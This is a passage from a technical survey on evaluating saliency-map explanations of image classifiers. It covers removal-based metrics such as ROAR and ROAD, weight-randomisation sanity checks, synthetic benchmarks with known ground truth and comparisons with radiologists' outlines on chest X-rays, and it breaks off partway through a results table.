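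*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the choice of fill strongly affects how methods rank under deletion and insertion. A fill can also match an assumption built into an explanation method. Integrated gradients often measures importance relative to a black image, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills with a dataset's average colour to avoid using the same reference. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. Averaging makes the score less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but it hides any disagreement between the fills, so the separate results are worth publishing too.

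*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* notes that results also depend on how large the removed pieces are and on whether the evaluator tracks the predicted class or the true one. Piece size is probably part of why Grad-CAM came last in Lu and colleagues' removal test without retraining.

### Remove and retrain

Covering part of a photograph can make a classifier fail regardless of what was covered. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information.

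Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), includes this retraining. The researchers compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch. They repeat the training five times at each level. If the maps are faithful, accuracy should fall further than when random pixels are replaced.

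Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random on any of three datasets, and often did worse. Averaging the maps from noisy copies of an image with SmoothGrad didn't help, but squaring the maps before averaging them helped a lot, as did taking their variance instead of their mean.

The researchers used a small artificial dataset to test the effect of retraining. Only 4 of its 16 features were informative, and they removed these last, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would have if the order had been good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

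The drawback is that ROAR tests a different model. Suppose the original boat classifier relies on water, but a network could also learn to recognise boats by their hulls. If researchers remove the water from every training photograph, the new network will learn the hulls and remain accurate. ROAR will then give a poor score to the map that highlights water, even though that map correctly showed what the original classifier relied on. *GANMEX* (2020) notes more generally that ROAR's scores reflect which features are informative in the dataset more than they reflect one particular model.

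Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant cues, but reply that if accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. Song and colleagues give a counterexample in which each image has two pixels, each randomly on or off, and the label is the value of the first. The model being explained relies on the first pixel in half of the cases and on the second in the other half, and the maps correctly highlight whichever pixel it used. Removing the highlighted pixel therefore leaves the label readable half the time. Maps that always highlight the first pixel would contain no information about the model, but they would get a better ROAR score because removing that pixel always removes the label.

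The same thing happens with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred saliency maps before running ROAR, and the average score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though blurring uses only the finished map and so can't add information about the model. These comparisons share datasets and methods, and some of the differences were small, but an improvement this consistent is hard to dismiss. Blurring probably helps because ROAR favours masks that remove connected patches, which Song and colleagues showed by comparing random rectangles with random pixels.

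### Filling in instead of retraining

The outline of the removed area can also reveal the correct class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted area leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can infer the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

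They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to check how much the shape of the removed area reveals about a photograph's class. A network that saw only the masks marking the removed areas reached almost 80% accuracy with one explanation method, compared with 85% for full photographs.

Their alternative, remove-and-debias (ROAD), makes the holes harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours:

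$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The first sum covers the four pixels that share an edge with the missing pixel, and the second covers the four that touch it at a corner. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the software solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averages.

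A common form of the score compares two orders of removal. At each fraction $k$ in a chosen set $K$, it takes the class score after removing the least relevant pixels and subtracts the score after removing the most relevant:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left[f(x_{\text{least},k}) - f(x_{\text{most},k})\right]$$

A faithful map should score high because its lowest-ranked pixels hardly matter and its highest-ranked ones matter a lot. For example, with the independent boat and water cues, three equal regions, and removals of one third and two thirds, a map that ranks the regions water, boat, sky scores 0.5, and one that ranks them boat, water, sky scores 0.4.

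Rong and colleagues tested whether the two orders of removal rank explanation methods alike. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the rankings of eight methods was −0.01. With their in-filling, it was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. The in-filling also made rankings with and without retraining agree closely (0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders), so they dropped the retraining, which cut the time to evaluate one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

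ROAD is a substantial improvement, and it tests the original model. But consistency between two removal orders doesn't prove that either one measures faithfulness. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map improved its ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the metric still favours connected patches. Averaging neighbouring pixels also can't reconstruct a large missing object. It leaves a smooth blur, which may be as unlike the classifier's training images as a grey patch.

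### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomise the network's weights and compute a second map for the same image. The guessing-game control does this too, but Adebayo et al. directly measure how similar the two maps are. A faithful map should change a great deal, because the randomised network no longer uses the boat or the water as it learned to.

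One version of the test randomises the network cumulatively from the output layer down, which took 17 steps for the Inception v3 network. The other randomises one layer at a time and keeps the rest intact, to show which layers a map depends on.

However much of the network was randomized, maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, while those from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Yet Guided Grad-CAM had done well in Selvaraju and colleagues' faithfulness test, which covers parts of the image. Both results can hold because a map that always traces the object's edges will agree with such a test whenever the network relies on the object. Adebayo and colleagues found that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

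Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by differences in pixel values, so the shape of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomized much of the network. The rank correlation with the original map remained substantial when they ignored the signs of the values, but when they kept the signs, it dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. Whether integrated gradients passes the test therefore depends on a processing choice that papers don't always report.

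A companion test trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network had learned nothing about what the classes look like, but its guided backpropagation maps still highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Passing doesn't establish faithfulness, since a program that used the weights only to generate random noise would also pass. Failing is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the results depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. In a photograph of one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both highlight the object because nothing else is there.

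### A nearly uniform map with a good score

Some popular metrics can give a good score to a map that contains no information. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, which darkens low-valued areas, and measures the proportion of the class score lost. A smaller drop is better, so a map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect result by leaving the image unchanged.

A composite score called ADCC was meant to prevent this. It combines Average Drop ($AD$) with complexity ($Cmx$), which is roughly the map's average value, and coherency ($Chn$), the correlation between the map and a new map computed from the darkened image:

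$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{Chn} + \frac{1}{1-Cmx} + \frac{1}{1-AD}}$$

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) shows that a map can get a high ADCC score without depending on the image. Its "HalfCAM" map has the value 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map only halves the brightness, which a classifier can usually cope with. The map is the same for every image, so its coherency can be perfect. If the drop is 0.1, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73.

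On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real explanation methods. HalfCAM scored low on ROAD because nearly all of its pixels are tied, so removing the "most relevant" pixels has nearly the same effect on the classifier as removing the "least relevant" ones. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues have stopped reporting Average Drop because of an earlier criticism of it.

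ROAD can also miss flaws in a map, because it uses only the order of the pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which made most of the picture look important, and the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their proposed revision of the composite, ARCC, which replaces Average Drop with ROAD, fell from 0.83 to 0.63. ARCC rejects HalfCAM, but its complexity term is based on the assumption that good explanations are small. If a classifier really uses both the boat and a wide stretch of water, a faithful map has to cover both, and its ARCC score will be lower as a result.

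Another check is whether a map's values add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its score for a blank reference. For the boat photograph, that difference is 0.9, and a map that assigned all of it to the sky would pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to have this property pass trivially.

### Why a dog, or why a dog and not a cat

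All of these tests assume that a map has only one question to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, argue that a map can be faithful as an answer to one question and not to another. Suppose fur adds 3 points to a network's raw score for "dog" and 3 to its score for "cat", while a long snout adds 2 to "dog" only. The fur matters most if the question is "why a dog?", but only the snout matters if the question is "why a dog and not a cat?", because the fur raises both scores equally.

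Many methods need only a small change to explain why the model scored one class higher than another. Grad-CAM, for example, can use the gradient of the difference between the two class scores instead of the gradient of one score.

The usual deletion test tracks a probability, so it mixes the question of whether a region supports a class with the question of whether it favors that class over others. With two classes, the softmax probability of "dog" depends only on the difference between the raw scores, so removing fur that raises both scores equally would not change it. With a thousand classes, the probability depends on how far the "dog" score is above the scores of all the other classes. Tracking the raw score, which Simonyan and colleagues preferred for their maps, avoids this problem.

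Elisha and colleagues propose four scores, which also distinguish single classes from groups such as all breeds of dog. Each one blackens the highlighted pixels in steps from 10% to 90% of the image and takes the area under a curve:

| Score | Example of the question | What a faithful map should do when its region goes |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive contrastivity (CCS) | Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Leave the shih-tzu's probability well above the husky's |
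| Class-group contrastivity (CGC) | Why a husky and not another dog? | Lower the husky's probability and raise those of other dogs |
| Pointwise group score (PGS) | Why a dog? | Lower the average probability of the dog breeds |
| Contrastive group score (CGS) | Why a dog and not a cat? | Lower the dog breeds and raise the cat breeds |

For the first score, let the map show the evidence for class $B$ over class $A$, and let $x_\alpha$ be the image without the top fraction $\alpha$ of that evidence. Then

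$$\mathrm{CCS} = \mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\left[f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)\right]$$

They compared ten methods on four networks and three datasets. Iterated integrated attributions (IIA), which combines gradients from several layers, came first on all four scores in every comparison. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its CCS was 25.1, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. They report similar trends with fills other than black. Three of the four researchers helped develop IIA, so an independent comparison would be useful.

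They also conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, because the group scores were higher (46.2 for PGS against 5.4 for CGC in the same setting). This doesn't follow, because the formulas measure different quantities. CCS also needs to be compared with the result for a random order of removal, since even a useless map can get a high value if $A$ is already far ahead of $B$ in the intact image. The distinction between the questions is convincing and easy to adopt, whether or not these particular scores remain in use.

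### Combining the two results

A localisation score and a faithfulness score are more informative together than alone. Neither has a natural cut-off, but the score of a random map with patches of the same size can serve as one. In the table, "high" means clearly better than that random map on the same images. The faithfulness result should also hold for more than one fill.

| Localisation | Faithfulness | Likely causes | Next check |
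|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model uses the object and the map shows it. The model may also use context that the map leaves out, as with the boat map. | Remove everything except the object and see whether the score holds. |
| High | Low | The method traces objects or edges whatever the model does, or the model relies on something else. Redundant cues can also hide the effect of removal. | Randomise the weights. If the map changes, remove the object and the background separately and then together. |
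| Low | High | The model uses a shortcut or legitimate context, or the human reference is too narrow. | Test the model on photographs without the suspected cue, such as boats on trailers, and ask someone who knows the subject whether the region is relevant. |
| Low | Low | The map is noisy, explains the wrong class or answers a different question. The removal test may also suit the map's shape badly. | Confirm the class and the alignment of the map, then repeat the test with larger pieces and a second explanation method. |

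## Test images in which the model's evidence is known

Removing part of a photograph can show whether a model responds to it, but the result depends on what fills the hole. Another approach is to build the images and labels so that a model can succeed only by using a particular region. Researchers can then score saliency maps against that region with the usual formulas. The score still measures how well the positions match, but it is also evidence about faithfulness, because the region is what the model relies on rather than what people would point to.

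Researchers could build such a test for boats by pasting cut-out boats and cars onto the same mixture of lakes, fields and streets and training a network to name the vehicle. Water would appear behind cars as often as behind boats, so it wouldn't help the network tell them apart.

### What the construction has to guarantee

A localisation score in such a test measures faithfulness only under three conditions:

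1. Only the marked region helps to predict the label. The rest of the image adds nothing, either alone or in combination with that region.
2. The model is much more accurate than it could be without the region.
3. An intervention confirms the reliance. Changing the marked region changes the model's output, and changing the rest doesn't.

High accuracy doesn't show which evidence a model uses if an image contains two reliable cues. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined a set of dog and bird pictures from 2020 in which the background always matched the label. A network trained on the pictures was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone or both. A map that highlighted the dog therefore wasn't necessarily wrong, although the set's creators had treated the background as the only correct region.

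### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduces BAM, a benchmark of 100,000 images. Each image shows an object from one of ten classes, such as a dog or a backpack, pasted at a random place on one of ten kinds of scene. Every object class appears equally often in every scene class. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, with chance accuracy at 10% for both tasks. They then removed the object and the scene in turn to check which one each network used.

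| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Maps of the object network should therefore give the object much more importance than maps of the scene network do. Yang and Kim score each method by this difference, which cancels out any general tendency to highlight objects. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods. Guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both networks.

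Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks on images with dogs. In the first network's training images, dogs appeared in every bamboo forest and no other scene, so a dog identified the class. Each subsequent network had dogs in one more scene class, up to all ten, where a dog gave no information about the class. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six classes, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance therefore seems to drop abruptly, although Yang and Kim treat it as declining gradually, so the test is better at separating useful dogs from useless ones than at grading the levels in between.

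In another test, Yang and Kim add a dog to a scene and adjust its pixels until the network's scores are almost the same as without it. With the dog added, most methods, though not Grad-CAM or plain gradients, gave that area much more importance in over 80% of images. Yang and Kim count this as an error, but it may not always be one, because the adjusted dog could provide as much evidence as the part of the scene it covers.

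### Random labels and planted features

Zhou and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a network uses a planted feature even in natural photographs full of other cues. Their example is a set of X-rays in which a cancer centre stamps the time on its images. A network could use the stamp, but it could also use the tumours. To rule that out, they weaken the link between the original picture and its label. Each label stays the same with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, so a two-class network that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most

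$$p^* = \max(r,\,1-r)$$

At $r = 0.5$ the labels are coin flips, and only the planted feature can predict them.

The researchers trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species after assigning the labels at random. They added an artefact to all the images in one class, such as a watermark, a dimmed centre or a band of noise. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. The probability of guessing that well on 200 test images is below $10^{-43}$.

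None of the five explanation methods consistently put nearly all its importance in the altered region. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its importance in regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a uniform map would have scored 40%. The methods also didn't reliably detect faint artefacts, which people would be most likely to miss by eye.

A network can also use the absence of a feature as evidence. If one class has a watermark at the top of the image and the other has it at the bottom, a network could recognise the second class by the empty top edge, and a map that highlights that edge would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore mark both places in every image. The methods were often better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence, so their maps could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

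When $r$ is above 0.5, the original picture regains some value and the right division of importance is less clear. One answer is the Shapley value, the average contribution over possible orders that KernelSHAP estimates. Let $a(O)$ be the accuracy a perfect network would keep if it had only the original features, which is at most $r$. The planted feature raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1 if it comes first and from $a(O)$ to 1 if it comes second. Averaging the two gains and dividing by the total gain of 0.5 gives its share:

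$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-0.5)+(1-a(O))\right]}{0.5} = 1.5 - a(O) \ge 1.5 - r$$

At $r = 0.8$, the planted feature should get at least 70% of the importance. Even for SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, the expected trend was clear only for watermarks.

### Questions about rendered scenes, and mosaics

Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-rendered scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple solids of varying shape, colour, size and material on a grey surface. A network answers questions about the scene, and the software that generated each question also identifies the relevant objects. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions, each about one target object, and 100,000 complex questions that may involve counting or comparing several objects.

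Asking different questions changes the reference without changing the image. A program that outlines every solid would score poorly because it doesn't identify the one the question is about. The grey surface is the same in every image and gives no clue to the answer. The solids often overlap, which makes it harder to recognise one from the empty space around it.

The reference may still be too narrow. To answer "What colour is the small metal cube?", a network has to rule out the other objects, so assigning some importance to them could be correct. Arras and colleagues expect most, but not all, of the importance to fall on the target, so a modest shortfall is hard to interpret.

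Mosaics apply a similar idea to photographs. The grid pointing game joins several photographs of different classes, each of which the network classifies with high confidence, and measures the share of positive importance that falls in the cell showing the class being explained. Fresz and colleagues use mosaics of this kind. A network that receives the whole mosaic can still use the other cells, however, so importance outside the right cell isn't necessarily an error. In the strictest setting that Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced in 2022, each output of the network receives input from only one cell, so the other cells can't affect it and any importance assigned to them is an error. This requires rewiring the network, so the method no longer explains the original one.

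Mosaics test only whether a map highlights the right photograph. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a map that highlights the hull would still pass, because the hull and the water are in the same cell of the mosaic.

### Birds with removable parts

Researchers can also measure how much a network uses each region, instead of forcing it to use one. FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, contains artificial birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it as having 50 classes, each defined by a particular combination of parts. The software can render a bird without its beak and show the true background behind the beak, so there is no hole to fill. The training set includes birds with missing parts, so such images are not a new kind of input for the network.

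A part's importance is the drop in the class score when that part is removed. This reference comes from the model, so it remains valid when the model is wrong or relies on an odd feature. Domeniconi and colleagues list three qualities in the FunnyBirds score: whether a map covers the necessary parts, whether its values correlate with the measured drops, and whether it highlights the right parts when the class in question changes. Redundant parts are still a problem, as in other removal tests.

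In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to black-and-white silhouettes, as well as to time series and tables. Without colour, some classes looked identical, which left 47. They compared six explanation methods with the measured importance of each part, using two scores that gave nearly opposite results. The first, similarity, adds up the overlap between the two distributions of importance:

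$$\mathrm{SIM} = \sum_j \min(e_j, g_j)$$

Here $e_j$ is the importance the map assigns to $j$ and $g_j$ is the measured importance, and each sums to 1 over all $j$. If the measured importance is 0.6 for the beak and 0.4 for the wings, a map that assigns them 0.2 and 0.5 and puts 0.3 on the background scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The other score, a form of AUC, measures how well a map ranks relevant pixels above randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

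| Method | Similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

LIME ranked last on similarity but first on AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the superpixels in LIME and KernelSHAP separate the bird from the background, but the methods then distribute importance wrongly among the bird's parts. A test that marked only the whole bird would not have detected this error.

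### Rules that combine several objects

In most of these tests, one region decides the label. Kim and colleagues suspected that methods would do worse when a network uses several regions, and built SMERF to test this. Its images are black, 64 pixels square, and contain up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers choose a rule, label the images by it and train a network on them. To confirm that the network has learned the rule, they check its accuracy on every combination of objects, including combinations that differ by a single object.

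Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". The other five are complex. In one, the answer depends on the large box when the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise.

A method passed if more than half of its importance fell on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference image, passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. Under the complex rules, the average share of importance on relevant objects was mostly below half. Only a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation passed on all such combinations under a complex rule, and only when the rule required both boxes.

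Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a viewer couldn't tell which rule a network followed. Even under the simple rules, adding an irrelevant object shifted importance away from the relevant one.

SMERF's reference is also incomplete because it includes only visible objects. Under the conditional rule described above, an image with the small box but no large box gets the answer 0 because the large box is missing, yet the reference marks only the small box. Some of the poor results for complex rules may therefore reflect the difficulty of showing absence on a map. Zhou and colleagues handle this by marking the empty place as well.

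### Busy backgrounds and hand-built networks

A plain background makes the object easy to find. In May 2026, Domeniconi and colleagues introduced a harder set, which places filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and some are very small. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the pages don't predict the label. The networks were about 99% accurate on pages they hadn't seen in training, so the researchers infer that the networks relied on the shapes.

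That inference holds for the pages, but it doesn't determine which pixels belong in the reference. A network can tell an empty circle from a filled one by whether the page shows through the middle. If the reference contains only the ring, importance in the middle will count as a mistake.

The researchers used the set mainly to judge other scores. They measured how closely maps from ten explanation methods matched the shapes, then checked how well scores that need no reference agreed with those measurements. Their own composite score, ARCC, agreed best on this set and was about level with ROAD on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, which can give a nearly uniform map a good score, agreed least on both sets.

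Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) add further control in *XAI-Units* by writing some of the networks' weights by hand, so what these networks compute is known. Each one takes tables of numbers as input and performs one simple operation, such as a weighted sum or a logical AND. These networks are useful for finding faults in software. For example, DeepLIFT should have ignored the irrelevant inputs of one network, but a widely used implementation had an average error of 62.9. Applying the method as its inventors recommend reduced the error to zero.

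For its image tests, XAI-Units uses trained networks and pictures of shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, three methods placed 94% to 96% of their importance inside the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer. When certain shapes tended to appear on certain backgrounds, the shares fell to roughly half for both networks, as they should if the networks had learned to use the background.

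Lee and colleagues suggest that the transformer scored lower on the balanced images because it attends freely to the whole picture. The explanation methods could equally be less accurate for transformers. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because the transformer was only 82% accurate on those images and the convolutional network 86%, so either model may have been responding to irrelevant background. Swapping the background behind each shape and recording the change in output would help to separate the two possibilities.

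### Suppressor variables

A model can use an image region that has no statistical link to the label. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and Haufe and colleagues have studied the problem it causes for explanations.

Suppose the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the brightness of an object is $x_1 = y + d$, where $d$ is the lighting, which varies from picture to picture regardless of the label. A patch of background has brightness $x_2 = d$. The background has no correlation with the label, but a network can compute

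$$x_1 - x_2 = (y + d) - d = y$$

and be right every time. If the lighting follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of $x_1$ alone gives the right label only 84% of the time.

Haufe and colleagues consider a map that highlights $x_2$ misleading, because people would conclude that the background contains information about the label. But the network uses $x_2$, and changing it changes the output, so a faithful map has to include it if ground truth means what the model uses.

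In some of these constructions, a network may also use evidence outside the marked region. Random labels ensure that it can't do well without the planted feature, but not that it uses nothing else. To detect a dimmed centre, for instance, a network might compare the centre with the edges, whose brightness is unrelated to the label. Zhou and colleagues expect nearly all the importance to fall in the dimmed region, which is too strict if the network makes that comparison. A network could use the grey surface in CLEVR-XAI in the same way, since the lighting varies between scenes. Researchers can test whether a network uses the surroundings by altering them while leaving the marked region unchanged.

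### From constructed images to photographs

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, although passing guarantees nothing. Results from SMERF support this. Scores fell further when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, and on SMERF's worst combination of objects every method scored far below the pass mark even under the simple rules.

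A constructed test can be hard in ways that photographs aren't. A test with very small shapes penalises a coarse map that might be adequate for a dog filling half the frame. Hand-built networks can also be unrepresentative of trained ones. In one of Lee and colleagues' networks, one input cancels another, which leaves gradients of zero and makes both inputs look irrelevant. Three gradient-based methods had an error of 0.175 on that network, but 0.06 to 0.11 on networks that had learned the same task, perhaps because a trained network spreads the cancellation over many units.

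Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run that avoids some of this uncertainty. Before explaining the real model, developers add a known feature to their own images, train a network that has to use it, and check whether the chosen explanation method finds it. The images, type of network and settings then match the real task, although the added feature may be easier or harder to detect than a real shortcut.

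### Context features in ordinary photographs

A compromise is to keep natural photographs, have people identify possible shortcuts and test whether the model uses each one. *Salient ImageNet* supports this by having five online workers judge, for each pair of a class and a visual feature, whether the feature belongs to the main object or to its surroundings. For boats, workers would presumably assign the water to the surroundings, and researchers would count it as a shortcut only if the model responded to it.

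In *Seeing Through Distractions* (October 2026), Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera used these judgements to find context features whose effect changes sign. They divided each photograph into 49 patches, covered different combinations of them and recorded the class score. They kept a region if it usually raised the score when the rest of the visible image gave weak evidence and usually lowered it when that evidence was strong. This left 354 regions for a ResNet-50 and 108 for a ViT-B/16, all from correctly classified photographs.

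In one photograph of a stove with a visible flame, the score for "stove" was 9.00 with a particular set of other patches in view, and adding the flame reduced it to 7.80. The flame's Shapley value was nevertheless 3.60, because Shapley values average its effect over many combinations of patches, including those in which little else is visible.

The study compares them with the least core, another way of dividing the score. If $v(S)$ is the score with only the set of patches $S$ visible, the least core chooses credits so that every set receives at least

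$$v(S) - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest allowance that makes this possible. It gave the flame 0.85. Across all the selected regions, the average credit was 2.34 with Shapley values and 1.26 with the least core for ResNet-50, and 2.18 and 1.65 for ViT-B/16. In 200 control regions per network, chosen without the workers' labels and without the change of sign, the least core gave slightly more credit than Shapley values did.

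These results don't show that Shapley values are wrong. The flame does raise the score when little of the stove is visible, and an average should reflect that. The lower credit also follows largely from how the least core works. If the image scores higher without a region than with it, the least core must credit the other regions with at least that higher score, minus the allowance. This leaves the region little or no credit beyond the allowance. Nagarajan and colleagues limit their conclusions to the regions they selected. They also covered patches with a uniform average colour, so their measurements, unlike those from FunnyBirds, depend partly on how the network reacts to unfamiliar images.

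## Medical images outlined by experts

A misread saliency map could do the most harm in a hospital. A doctor who sees a heatmap over a suspicious patch of lung may assume the software has detected the disease there and skip a second look. Radiologists' annotations also seem to be the ideal human reference, because radiologists know what a tumour looks like and where it ends. Cerekci, Alis and colleagues, for example, had three radiologists draw boxes on mammograms to test saliency maps for breast cancer detection. Because such annotations are expensive, developers often use a classifier's saliency maps to show where the disease is, as in weakly supervised localisation.

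### Evidence outside the outline

A medical classifier can also rely on evidence outside the expert's outline. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it through a tube. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* that a chest tube implies a pneumothorax, even though much of the tube may lie outside the outline. A classifier that relies on tubes could do well on a hospital's archived images but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

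Some shortcuts cannot be outlined. Arun and colleagues add that low lung volumes and the look of an image from a portable X-ray machine both suggest that the patient is in hospital, which could be associated with pneumonia. Evidence can also be the absence of a feature, as when radiologists detect a pneumothorax partly by the lack of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest.

Checking that the maps look anatomically sensible doesn't exclude these possibilities. *AI-Based Detection of Osteoporosis on Dental Radiographs* uses Grad-CAM for such a check and acknowledges that the check can't rule out shortcut learning. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* warns that a plausible map may come from normal anatomy or an image artefact.

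### Chest X-rays and a second panel of radiologists

In 2022, Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a comparison of saliency maps with radiologists' outlines. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* concluded from the results that saliency maps may not be ready for clinical use.

The comparison used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients and covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others, who also knew which findings were present, outlined the same images and marked the most representative point of each finding. Their agreement with the reference outlines served as a human benchmark, which most studies of saliency maps lack.

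Saporta and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on three convolutional networks (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4). They also tested Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion on DenseNet121 alone. They scored the maps by IoU and the pointing game. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally did best, but its IoU was on average 24.0% lower than the second panel's, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for IoU and 65.9% for hit rate.

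Accurate classification didn't guarantee good localisation. The network detected support devices with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the peak of its map fell on a device only 35.5% of the time.

Grad-CAM did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings. In separate regressions, IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest findings than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least. Much of this could be because the maps are coarse. Saporta and colleagues note that Grad-CAM's 14 by 14 grid covers an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is roughly 140 pixels across, too coarse to trace a thin tube or a small nodule.

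The radiologists didn't agree closely with each other either. The second panel's highest average IoU was 0.72, for an enlarged heart. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double the panel's. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the panel's for any finding, so the gap in IoU probably reflects how differently the two groups of radiologists outlined a finding with vague edges.

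Saporta and colleagues also found that IoU rose with the network's confidence, and they suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network is confident. Part of this relationship comes from their scoring rule, which blanked the map whenever the predicted probability was below a cut-off, so a missed finding got an IoU of zero. In the pointing game, which had no such rule, confidence was associated with better localisation for only four of the ten findings.

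### Four tests of the same maps

Arun and colleagues had already asked whether a map that localises well also depends on the network. They tested eight explanation methods in four ways on two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia.

They measured localisation with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to the pixel average precision that Choe and colleagues recommend. They compared the maps with a fixed control, made by averaging all the training and validation references, and with networks trained directly on the outlines or boxes. Then they randomised the classifier's weights and checked whether each method's maps changed. Finally, they compared maps from two separately trained copies of one network, and from two different networks.

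In the table, the first answer in each cell is for pneumothorax and the second is for pneumonia. A map counts as similar if its structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images, exceeds 0.5.

| Method | Localises better than the average reference | Changes enough with random weights | Similar after retraining | Similar for another network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | No / no | No / yes | No / no | No / no |
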